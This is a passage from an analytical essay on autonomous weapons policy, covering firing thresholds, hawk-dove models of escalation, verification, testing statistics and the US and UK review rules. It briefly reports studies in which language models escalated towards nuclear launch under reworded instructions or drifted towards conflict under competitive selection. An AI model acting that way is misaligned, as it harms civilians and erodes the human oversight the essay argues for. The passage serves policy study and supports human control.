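Arkin's weights and Payne's rules depend on the assumption that people can turn a moral judgement about killing into instructions for a machine without damaging the judgement. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts this in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). Schwarz argues that much recent writing on autonomous weapons treats ethics as a technical problem whose solution can be calculated. One example is the philosopher Eric Riesen's 2022 argument that armies should use such weapons because they spare soldiers physical, psychological and moral harm. Riesen borrowed from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, the limits within which a system should work as intended, and accepted that some deaths would be nobody's fault.

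Schwarz objects that this reasoning treats responsibility for killing as a hazard to the person who kills and ignores the people who die. A later essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), adds that responsibility originally meant answering to someone, and that it is a relation between people in which those subjected to force count as human beings, not data points. Schwarz fears that if "responsible AI" comes to mean only meeting legal and technical requirements, people may forget what ethical thinking involves.

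This would count against exchange rates between strikes as much as against Riesen. The officer who told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes statistically seems to have stopped asking about the particular man on the list. We can't tell from one officer's testimony how much of this was due to the software and how much to the pressure of the war, but it describes the change that Schwarz fears. Biggar rejects a similar worry, the philosopher Shannon Vallor's prediction that AI will deprive soldiers of practice in moral judgement. He answers that drone pilots still make decisions and are less likely to be misled by fear or anger. That answer is less reassuring about an official who sets a threshold once and never sees the people it affects.

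The main answer to Schwarz is that any machine able to fire by itself will do so under some conditions and not others. It will therefore act as though someone had put a number on a life, even if people refuse to do so. If nobody chooses the conditions, the training data, a default value or an engineer working on a different problem will determine them. Lockheed's engineers made a shot from 800 feet almost worthless to their agents, apparently without meaning to discourage it.

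Schwarz could accept all this and still conclude that armies shouldn't use such machines, and nothing in the answer refutes that. But the answer does count against an army that uses one while claiming that the machine's caution is too delicate a matter to write down. An army that uses one should still respond to Schwarz's objection by having the people who set the figure regularly examine individual strikes, including those that killed the wrong people, so that they don't know their decision only as a percentage.

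### What a written justification would contain

Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt prefer regulating autonomous weapons to banning them. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, they set three conditions for using such weapons ethically. Sound moral aims must guide the design, the technology must be good enough to achieve those aims, and the decision to deploy must follow the norms of just war. They treat these conditions as separate, so a weapon designed for a humane purpose still fails if its camera is too poor to achieve it. A justification for a particular setting must meet all three conditions and be more specific, as this example for the drone over the road shows.

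| What it must state | Example for a threshold of 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| Which risks the setting changes, and who bears them | Drivers may die by mistake, and a nearby town may suffer rockets if the drone waits |
| The value placed on each outcome | One wrongful strike outweighs 19 correct ones |
| The attitude to risk, and whose it is | Neutral, on the ministry's authority, and commanders may only be more cautious |
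| What the drone does before firing | It circles for a better view, even if that exposes it to fire |
| What the drone's own survival is worth | Its price, plus any lives that depend on it before a replacement arrives |
| How foreign civilians compare with the army's own people | The ministry would choose the same figure if its own citizens used the road |
| Why the figure satisfies the law | Doubt remaining at 95 per cent is not the kind that requires an attacker to hold fire |
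| Evidence that the score means what it appears to mean | At least 95 in 100 vehicles with this score, on roads like this one, were launchers |
| The total harm to expect | Up to about 10 wrongful strikes in 200 |
| When the setting lapses | After twelve hours, or once refugees start using the road |

Officials should also explain in the justification why they rejected a higher and a lower figure, and what the enemy could do if it learned the one they chose. A named official should sign the justification. Some entries will be hard to complete, especially the one about the army's own citizens, because a ministry may find that it would have chosen 99 per cent for a road at home. It would then need a reason for the difference that it could give the people who use the road abroad. Until officials can complete every entry, they don't know enough to let the drone fire by itself, and it should send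 the picture to an operator and wait.

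## Pressure from rivals towards aggressive settings

A ministry could complete every entry in that justification and still choose a bad setting, because the right setting also depends on what its rivals choose. Aggressiveness here means readiness to force a confrontation with a rival state's forces or to fire on them first. Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each ministry reasons that a drone that presses forward will usually make a cautious one turn back, and each is right as long as the other side's drones are cautious. If both send drones that press forward, they get fights that neither wanted. The people of both countries and anyone fishing in the strait bear the risk.

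### The hawk-dove game

Biologists devised the hawk-dove game in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. Two players compete for a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for it, while a dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. Two doves each get the prize half the time, so each averages 2. When two hawks fight, one gains 4 and the other loses 10, so each averages −3.

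| A player's choice | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If *p* is the share of hawks, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*). Hawks therefore do better than doves when *p* is below 0.4 and worse when it is above 0.4. At 0.4, nobody gains by switching, and everyone averages 1.2, although they would all get 2 if they were all doves.

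Cheap uncrewed machines might reduce the damage to the loser of a fight from 10 to 5. Two hawks would then lose only 0.5 each on average, the stable share of hawks would rise to 80 per cent, and everyone's average would fall to 0.4. The smaller damage leaves the players worse off because it raises the share of meetings that end in a fight from 16 to 64 per cent. The fishing crews may be worse off still, because the damage is reduced only for the machines' owners. If each fight endangers the crews as much as before, they face four times the danger.

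If the harm from fighting is less than the value of the prize, each state does best as a hawk whatever its rival does, so both fight. The choice is then a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Gogoll and Müller described for self-driving cars, but there is no government above the two states to impose a common setting.

These numbers are invented, so they indicate only the direction of the effect, not its size. The model pairs strangers at random from a large population, whereas two navies know each other and meet every week. It assumes that the players are equally strong, never mistake a retreat for an attack, and can lose no more than a fixed amount, but a real fight over a strait could spread. Players can have only two dispositions and cannot announce which one they have.

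### Selection by competition

A ministry may end up with an aggressive machine without intending to. Developers and buyers both keep the systems that perform well and discard the others. Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, aggression and risk-seeking in people. They suggest that competitive training could produce the same traits in machines, especially if developers judge each agent by how well it does relative to its opponents.

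Scoring a system by its margin over an opponent can favor aggression, as the hawk-dove game shows. A hawk beats a dove by 4, two hawks tie because both average −3, and two doves also tie. Two hawks suffer the same average losses from fighting, so those losses cancel out of the score, and the hawk would come out ahead even if losing a fight took away 1,000 points. Lockheed's team chose its air combat agent by its margin of wins over losses. That is reasonable for a duel, but it would be a poor way to choose a patrol drone when both sides would rather avoid a fight.

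Evidence from trained agents is thin. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, Vallinder and Hughes had language models, none of which controlled a weapon, play a cooperation game over several generations, with each generation able to inherit successful strategies. Claude's populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4's began at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini's were often below 60 per cent. Competition did not push every model towards conflict, and each model's starting disposition made a large difference. Hammond and colleagues list as open questions whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance does, and whether any such effect persists after later training.

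A defence ministry can score its own side's losses as well as who wins, and test each agent against hesitant opponents as well as bold ones. A tournament among agents that always fight would not reveal whether an agent attacks a rival that is already turning back.

### Commitments that a rival can see

When only two states play the game, a state gains by convincing the other that it will never give way. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy in the Cold War, explained that a player can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, as long as the opponent knows it. If one state's drones visibly cannot turn back, its rival must choose between a fight worth −3 and a retreat worth 0, so it retreats. Troops stationed on an ally's border can deter similarly, because their government would find it very hard to stay out of a war that began with their deaths.

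A setting in a drone's software works badly as a commitment because rivals can't see it. A secretly aggressive setting therefore produces more fights without deterring rivals from approaching. Announcing the setting helps only a little, because engineers can change it overnight, as they did with the software on the X-62A. A promise of restraint has the same weakness, because a rival can't be sure the setting will stay the same.

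A rival can try to discover the setting by provoking the drone and watching what it does. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by Tom Shugart for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that states may do this deliberately. Secrecy may therefore cause some of the close encounters that a ministry wants to avoid. But publishing everything would show the enemy exactly what it could do without provoking a response. A state could instead publish a general rule, such as that its drones will defend themselves if fired on, and keep the exact distances and confidence levels secret. To make the rule credible, the state would have to follow it over time, and every major software update would make its past conduct weaker evidence of how its drones will behave.

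States can make a threat more credible by automating it. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives states a reason to take people out of the decision. Their example is Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders could no longer order it. But an automated system may also carry out its threat in response to a false alarm. And if both sides bind themselves before learning what the other has done, they end up in the fight that the commitments were meant to prevent.

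### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore these problems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

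During the conflict, players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but the fighting killed people, and "It was a different game after that." In hawk-dove terms, fighting did the players little harm at first but much more later.

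Kenneth Payne, speaking from memory on a Carnegie Council podcast, attributed the escalation to the players' uncertainty about how much the enemy had delegated to machines. They tended to assume that it had delegated more than they had and would escalate sooner, so they felt pressure to move first. If he remembers correctly, uncertainty about the enemy's settings was enough to create that pressure, whatever those settings were.

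The game is better evidence about people than about machines. Payne believed that no computers took part, in which case the imagined systems could behave only as the participants expected. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists general weaknesses of wargames, including few runs, uncontrolled differences between players and a bias towards action. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games built to simulate combat for questions about deterrence or controlling escalation. RAND's game was designed for those questions, though RAND calls the work exploratory. The game shows that experienced people could plausibly fall into such a spiral, but it doesn't show how often they would.

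It also raises a doubt about the players' signals. Giving a drone more autonomy can signal resolve only if the rival finds out, and according to CNAS, outsiders can't readily verify whether a craft is operating autonomously. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. That fits Schelling's argument, because everyone can see a crew, and its government can't easily treat the crew's deaths as a loss of equipment.

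### Escalation at machine speed

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and begin or widen a conflict before people can stop them. He compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Competition had made the algorithms much faster than the people overseeing them. A stock exchange was able to halt trading that day, but nobody has the authority to pause a war.

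An aggressiveness setting that is safe against a restrained opponent can lead to escalation against an equally aggressive one. Suppose each side's drones answer an attack with a fixed multiple of the force they received, and each side replies once per round. If one side's multiple is 1.25 and the other's is 0.7, the force in each round is 0.875 times that in the round before, and the exchange dies out. If both use 1.25, the force grows by more than half each round and is over nine times as great after five rounds. A ministry that tested its 1.25 drones only against restrained opponents would see every exchange die out and could miss this risk.

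Faster replies leave people less time to notice and intervene, but they don't cause the growth. With multiples of 1.25 and 0.7, faster machines would only finish sooner. If both sides use 1.25 and each reply takes six seconds, those five rounds take a minute. In Iraq in 2003, the operators of an American missile defence system also had a minute to override it when it mistook a British aircraft for a threat. They trusted the system, and it killed both people on board.

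*Algorithmic Stability*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that nobody has properly tested the claims about flash wars. In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly split them into two groups and told only one how far a fictional nuclear rival had integrated AI into its decisions. The rival then escalated according to a fixed script. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves.

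With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also tested how people act when they know more or less about a rival's AI, not what happens when weapons respond to each other in seconds. CSIS argues that leaders are unlikely to hand all their decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. This is less reassuring for two drones over a strait, whose makers have already delegated the first shots, than for a decision to go to war. The group without information about the rival's AI wanted more surveillance to learn about it, though some players feared that the rival would misread this. CSIS and RAND therefore agree that not knowing the other side's systems makes people uneasy, even though the CSIS players did not escalate as a result.

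### When caution invites attack

The strongest reason for an aggressive setting is that a rival may exploit a cautious one. In the hawk-dove game, a population of only doves isn't stable, because a single hawk would win every prize. A pilot likewise has less to fear from interfering with a drone that won't shoot back. Russian pilots harassed American MQ-9 drones over Syria, and in March 2023 a Russian aircraft collided with one over the Black Sea and caused it to crash.

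But a drone that shot back would have been attacking a Russian crew. Nobody died in the collision, and the United States lost only a machine. CNAS thinks uncrewed craft can help stabilise such confrontations by adding a "half-rung" to the ladder of escalation, because states can act against them without the stakes of attacking a crew. Tolerating some harassment may be worthwhile for the sake of that stability, provided it doesn't encourage a rival to try the same against a crewed ship.

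Another option besides hawk and dove is the retaliator, which behaves like a dove until the other side attacks, then fights back. Two retaliators share the prize and average 2 each. A hawk that meets a retaliator gets a fight and averages −3, so hawks can't spread among retaliators as they can among doves. The ministry's machine can therefore be slow to fire first and still reliably answer a clear attack.

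This disposition is weak because it depends on recognising an attack. At the original cost of 10, every fight lowers the pair's average from 2 to −3. If retaliators misread harmless approaches and start fights in 10 per cent of their meetings, they average 1.5. At 16 per cent they average 1.2, which is no better than the mixture of hawks and doves. Retaliators therefore need to be cautious in judging whether they have been attacked. They also need to keep their reply no stronger than the attack, or the exchange will escalate as in the earlier calculation.

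Another objection is that a cautious force may be useless once a war has begun. CNAS expects the United States and China to disrupt each other's communications, so a drone that always waits for permission might do nothing. It also notes that naval missile warfare favors whichever side attacks effectively first. These are good reasons to have a separate wartime setting, but not to use it on patrol, where the same advantage in striking first makes a mistaken shot more dangerous. A ministry with two settings must also decide who may switch between them, because a rival that suspected a switch would have a reason to attack before it took effect.

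### Limits and shared practices

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed not to launch any major military operation unless a person was involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CBS News reported that they had already agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety. Such an understanding could discourage the automatic threats that rely on removing people. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. The word "major" also seriously limits the agreement, because it excludes smaller actions, such as a patrol drone returning fire, that could start a major operation.

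Rules for everyday encounters address that problem more directly. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for preventing incidents at sea. CNAS credits the rules with reducing the number and severity of collisions, though Soviet warships still pushed against American ones in the 1980s. Many existing rules assume a crew. Some require a lookout at all times, which an uncrewed vessel can't literally provide. Shugart proposes extending the US-Chinese agreements to uncrewed craft, with radio frequencies for contacting them, a signal that an operator has lost control, and a ban on blinding their navigation sensors. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries reviewed their rules for air and sea encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, but it doesn't mention uncrewed craft.

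Shugart would have the United States adopt such practices even if China refused. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that experts reached the same conclusion in a tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the South China Sea. This is consistent with the lesson about lone doves, because being predictable is different from giving way on a prize. A drone that signals its turns and keeps its distance gives up little, and it reduces the risk of collision even with a reckless opponent. Shugart adds that the United States would probably program its craft that way anyway. The benefit is greatest in ordinary times. Shugart accepts that either side may set the rules aside in a serious crisis, and that a violation could then become an excuse to escalate.

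### What states can verify

An agreement on firing thresholds would be much harder to keep, because neither side could tell whether the other was complying. CNAS distinguishes what states could check from what they probably couldn't.

| Easier to check from outside | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude, if the craft is visible | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Lights, markings and broadcast signals | What the craft will do if attacked or closely approached |
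| Weapons carried openly | How its owner will react to losing it |
| Conduct in routine encounters | Whether a state or a private company is operating it |

The last of these is already a practical problem. According to Xinhua's *China warns against dangerous approaches to naval vessels* (2026), China issued the warning in July 2026 after media reported that a commercial drone had come near one of its warships. A commander who sees such a drone may not know which government, if any, sent it.

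Inspectors could ask to read the threshold itself, but the drone might fly the next day with a different value. Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that might prove which program produced a given output without revealing everything about the program. They also note that, in theory, agents could build trust by reading each other's code, though this has yet to find practical uses. Even proof that a drone was running an agreed program wouldn't show how a learned policy would behave in a crisis. Letting a rival test the program thoroughly enough to find out would also help the rival learn how to defeat the drone.

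Politics also makes verification harder. Shugart reports that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side and wants trust to come first, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. Limits on visible behaviour require less of both sides. If two states keep their armed drones 50 kilometres apart, each can check the distance by radar without learning anything about the other's software. If two drones then turned towards each other at a combined 500 metres per second, people on both sides would have 100 seconds to call them back before they met.

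## Testing, review and control of changes

A ministry can test its own drones, even though it can't inspect its rival's. Suppose it wants to know how often the drone with the 95 per cent threshold would fire on a truck full of farm workers. Testers send harmless trucks past it on a military range, and it holds fire every time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trucks they sent and how closely those trucks resembled the ones the drone will encounter in war.

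### How many trials are enough

Let *f* be the share of harmless trucks on which the drone would wrongly fire. The chance that it makes no mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the value of *f* at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3 / *n*

A hundred trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if the testers allow for one failure. The safety software on the X-62A passed all 14 of its test points, but 14 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. Its testers also deliberately chose some difficult cases, which is a good use of a few expensive flights, but the results can't be used to estimate a failure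 rate.

A drone that never fires would pass the test with harmless trucks perfectly, so testers also have to count the launchers it lets go.

A threshold takes much less work to test than a learned policy. If the drone logs its confidence score for each truck, testers can use one set of trials to work out what it would have done at thresholds of 75, 90 or 95 per cent. If engineers retrain it on a different reward, its scores and the way it flies may change, so testers have to run new trials.

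The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers use 300 trucks and fly past each one 100 times. If the drone always makes the same decision about the same truck, they have run 300 useful trials, not 30,000, and can rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent.

### Enemies and updates

An enemy can make a rare fault common. Suppose a drone mistakes a farm truck for a launcher one time in ten when a tarpaulin hangs over the load in a particular way, and one truck in 10,000 is covered like this. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so the drone has about a three in four chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. An enemy who discovers the fault can hang tarpaulins that way on every farm truck in a valley, so that the drones waste their missiles. The failure rate there rises to one in ten, although nobody has changed the drone.

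Random trials estimate how often a fault will occur by chance, not how often an opponent will cause it. A ministry should therefore pay a team to play the enemy and look for faults an opponent could cause. Even if the team finds none, a real enemy with more time might.

Updates cause a different problem, because the earlier trials tested software that the drone no longer runs. The Pentagon's January strategy aims to have new AI models in service within 30 days of release. Running 30,000 trials in that time would mean 1,000 a day, which is practical only in simulation. The X-62A's testers ran a million simulations overnight. A million simulations without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million, but they wouldn't test how the drone responds to tarpaulins if the simulator's developers hadn't thought to include them.

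Testers can save some work by replaying recordings of earlier trials through the new software. If it makes the same decision as the old software in all but ten of 30,000 recordings, people can examine those ten by hand. This works for a program that only classifies pictures, but works badly for a learned policy that also steers a drone, because the recordings don't show what the drone would have seen if it had turned differently. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, each day's results come from a slightly different version of it.

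### ASIMOV and the choice of test cases

In 2024 DARPA began a programme relevant to choosing which trials to run, called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). Contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Kitware, are to build simulations that generate many versions of a military scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. The programme, which doesn't develop weapons, aims to produce benchmarks that measure both how difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to act in it according to military values.

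Such benchmarks could help a commander more than an overall failure rate. A drone might make one mistake in 10,000 on an empty road and one in 50 beside a market, and a commander who knew both figures could keep it away from the market. But human ratings of difficulty may miss things that are difficult for a machine, such as a tarpaulin, which people would not rate as an ethical challenge.

Scoring a system's conduct also requires a standard. A benchmark can show whether a drone keeps to the threshold set for it, but someone still has to justify that threshold.

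### Whether a new setting makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States hasn't joined the Protocol, but its own rules also require legal reviews.

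A review of a rifle stays valid for decades because the rifle stays the same, but a review of the drone depends on its settings. The lawyers consider whether an attacker can direct the drone at a specific military objective, and they might reasonably answer yes if it fires at 95 per cent and no if it fires at 50.

The Protocol doesn't define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and the American rules cover the "modification" of a weapon as well as its purchase. Neither wording settles the drone's case. A ministry's lawyer could argue that the drone's function is to destroy launchers, whatever the threshold. A critic could reply that its function also includes leaving other trucks alone, and that a lower threshold alters how well it does that.

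Some lawyers would treat a setting as part of how a commander uses a weapon, like the choice of fuse for a bomb. The law already regulates use through the duty to take precautions in each attack. This view works for a threshold that the commander sets knowingly, within a range the reviewers have considered. It fails when a company retrains the software, because a commander can't take precautions against an undisclosed change.

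A more useful test is whether the change could alter the reviewers' conclusion. If they approved every threshold from 90 to 99 per cent, moving from 95 to 92 needs no new review, but moving to 75 does. A new reward function reopens at least the factual part of the review, because the earlier evidence came from a different policy. Instructions to a language model are the hardest case. Touchent found that telling a model to reason in English more than doubled how often it recommended a nuclear launch. No legal office could review every sentence that staff type, so a ministry would have to lock the standing instructions and let staff vary only the parts that testers have already varied.

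The objection to a broad duty of review is that it slows down repairs. If every change needs a full review, a fix for the tarpaulin fault could wait months for legal approval while the drone keeps hitting farm trucks. A ministry can meet most of this objection by letting commanders raise the threshold or ground the drone immediately, but requiring review before they relax any restriction. This rule still needs an exception for drones that protect towns, because holding fire there can also kill people.

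### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles and target only objects, such as incoming missiles.

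Before a weapon enters service, these officials must verify that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no figure, although it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum levels of risk and reliability. It also limits how much caution it requires. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and doesn't require the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

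A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request the operator's input. No equivalent rule sets the level of certainty required about the target.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Whether lowering the threshold requires a new review therefore depends on what the officials approved. If they approved a range, any value outside that range needs one. If they approved the drone without mentioning its threshold, a programme manager could claim that the algorithm is the same and only a number has changed.

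Smaller changes still require testing to check that they haven't degraded "critical safety features". The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate tests for each new "operating state", which the directive defines as a variable or set of variables reflecting the system's status. That definition is broad enough to include a firing threshold, but the directive never mentions one. A tester who doesn't think of the threshold as a safety feature could pass an update that makes the drone much more likely to fire.

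In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this waiver. Parts of the directive that the waiver doesn't cover also require weapons to be tested and reviewed for legality. It is unclear how often officials have used the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that an earlier Pentagon statement implied that no weapon had gone through it, though later statements were more ambiguous.

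The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that advises a headquarters, or a separate program, like Lavender, that only produces lists of names. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring such software under the rules, but it would also give officials much more to review.

These rules may soon change, or may already have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued by the White House on 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the rules and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the deadline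 was 3 September.

The memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of outside regulators. The officers who want a more aggressive setting may therefore belong to the same hierarchy as those who check it. A yearly review can keep the directive's definitions current, but engineers can change a weapon's software overnight, so it matters more whether the new text requires approval for changes to thresholds and instructions.

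### Britain's JSP 936

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to planning tools and language models as well as weapons. A British headquarters would therefore have to assess any model it used to compare courses of action.

A project's ethical risk determines who must approve it. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks, and a defence-wide committee handles major ones. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Staff rate the risk that would remain if the planned safeguards worked as intended. A drone with a strict limit on its threshold could therefore be rated low-risk and approved at a junior level, even if commanders in the field routinely override the limit.

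Staff must repeat the risk assessment when "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest that the overall risk has changed. This rule covers changes in disposition better than the American list does. If a drone starts firing twice as often, its outputs have changed, whether the cause was a changed threshold, a new reward or a reworded instruction. Staff must also assess each mode separately, so a drone with "cautious" and "balanced" modes needs an assessment of both. Where people and software adapt to each other, the ministry requires assurance of each team's behaviour case by case. That rule would presumably cover Collins Aerospace's mission software, which the company describes as adapting to its pilot.

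The British rules require staff to show that performance meets its targets with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They also allow a project, in suitable cases, to show that AI is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. A system can meet that standard while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters a human crew wrongly hits four farm trucks and six friendly vehicles, while a drone wrongly hits nine farm trucks and one friendly vehicle. Both make ten errors, but using the drone shifts most of the soldiers' risk to farmers.

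JSP 936 distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and the rules closest to reward functions use "should". Staff should justify and document the settings they choose when designing an algorithm and the performance measures they use to optimise it, but they are not required to. A British team could therefore write something like Lockheed's aggressiveness factor into a reward without recording why. The team must give later users enough information to take account of a model's risks, but JSP 936 only recommends listing the model's known errors and weaknesses.

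The ministry calls the document an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Each major defence organisation has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk wasn't public when *Supporting Resources*, a guide for project teams, described it. Without the toolkit, outsiders can't easily judge how large a change must be for staff to treat it as material.

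### Controls on each setting

Neither country requires the full set of controls that a firing threshold seems to need.

| Control | American directive (2023 text) | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted range for each setting | Not required, though attacks must stay within intended limits of time and area | Limits on behaviour required, but not a range for each setting |
| A named approver | Required for most new autonomous weapons, not for each value | Required for each use of AI, not for each value |
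| A record of each value and the reasons for it | Auditable methods and design documents required, but not reasons for each value | Recommended for design choices |
| Limits on changes in the field | Commanders must keep to the approved use | Staff must re-examine human control if the context of use changes |
| Later audit | Monitoring after the weapon enters service | Yearly statements with auditable evidence |

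The missing controls would be easy to add for a threshold. The drone's software could reject any value outside the approved range and record who changed it, when and why. An entry might show that a major lowered the threshold from 95 to 92 per cent at two in the morning because launchers had fired on a town. The new value could lapse at dawn unless a senior officer renewed it. An advance control directive could serve as the record if the people writing it gave their reasons.

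Auditors could then compare the record with the results. At a threshold of 95 per cent, 200 strikes should include no more than about ten wrongful ones. If investigators found 18, auditors should suspect that the scores had become less reliable than they were in testing, because accurate scores would produce 18 or more wrongful strikes only about 1 per cent of the time. However good the records are, auditors can't make this comparison unless somebody finds out what each truck was, which may be impossible behind enemy lines.

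*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a way for American defence programmes to connect such records with testing. A programme would state explicit claims about a system, attach the evidence for each, and maintain both for as long as the system is in use. For the drone, one claim might be that 95 in 100 vehicles with a given score are launchers. When the company retrained the software, the existing evidence would no longer support that claim, and officials could see which approvals had relied on it.

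If a learned policy has no single aggressiveness setting to lock, a ministry can still fix the software version, forbid training in the field and limit where the drone flies. It can also withdraw a drone that behaves unexpectedly, as JSP 936 requires when a system goes outside acceptable bounds.

### Whether choosing a setting counts as control

Campaigners and many governments want meaningful human control over weapons, meaning that people keep enough understanding and influence to be responsible for their use. JSP 936 uses the same phrase. The standard in the American directive is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a commander chooses a setting of 95 per cent at noon and the drone attacks a truck at midnight, while the commander is asleep, it is debatable whether the commander controlled that attack.

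In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people control an autonomous system if it responds to their relevant reasons for acting, and if someone involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. On this view, a well-chosen threshold may give more control than an operator who approves each strike after 20 seconds. The threshold reflects reasons that someone thought through, while the operator may only be confirming what the screen shows.

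Davidovic objects that judgement exercised while building and testing a system may be too remote from the particular strike, and that objection applies here too. The commander decided at noon how often the drone might be wrong but decided nothing about this truck, and the rules on distinction and precautions protect the people in it.

The time between the commander's choice of setting and the strike can be shortened. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any hour that something happens on the road that would have changed the commander's mind, such as refugees arriving. The chance that the setting is out of date is about 22 per cent after 12 hours and about 97 per cent after a week. An attack is therefore much more likely to reflect the commander's judgement if the setting lapses after a few hours than if it stays in force all week. A drone that stops and asks for instructions when it detects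 people on foot offers the same benefit.

The commander must also know what the setting does. If tests on similar roads show that vehicles scoring 95 per cent are nearly always launchers, the commander can understand and defend the risk of choosing 95. But if a company has retrained the software since those tests, the commander no longer knows what choosing 95 will do. Choosing a disposition in advance can therefore count as control over a short mission in a small, familiar area with tested, unchanged software, but not, on its own, over a week of attacks by a system whose behaviour under that setting nobody has measured.

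### The Geneva review conference

No treaty requires meaningful human control, and the UN weapons convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

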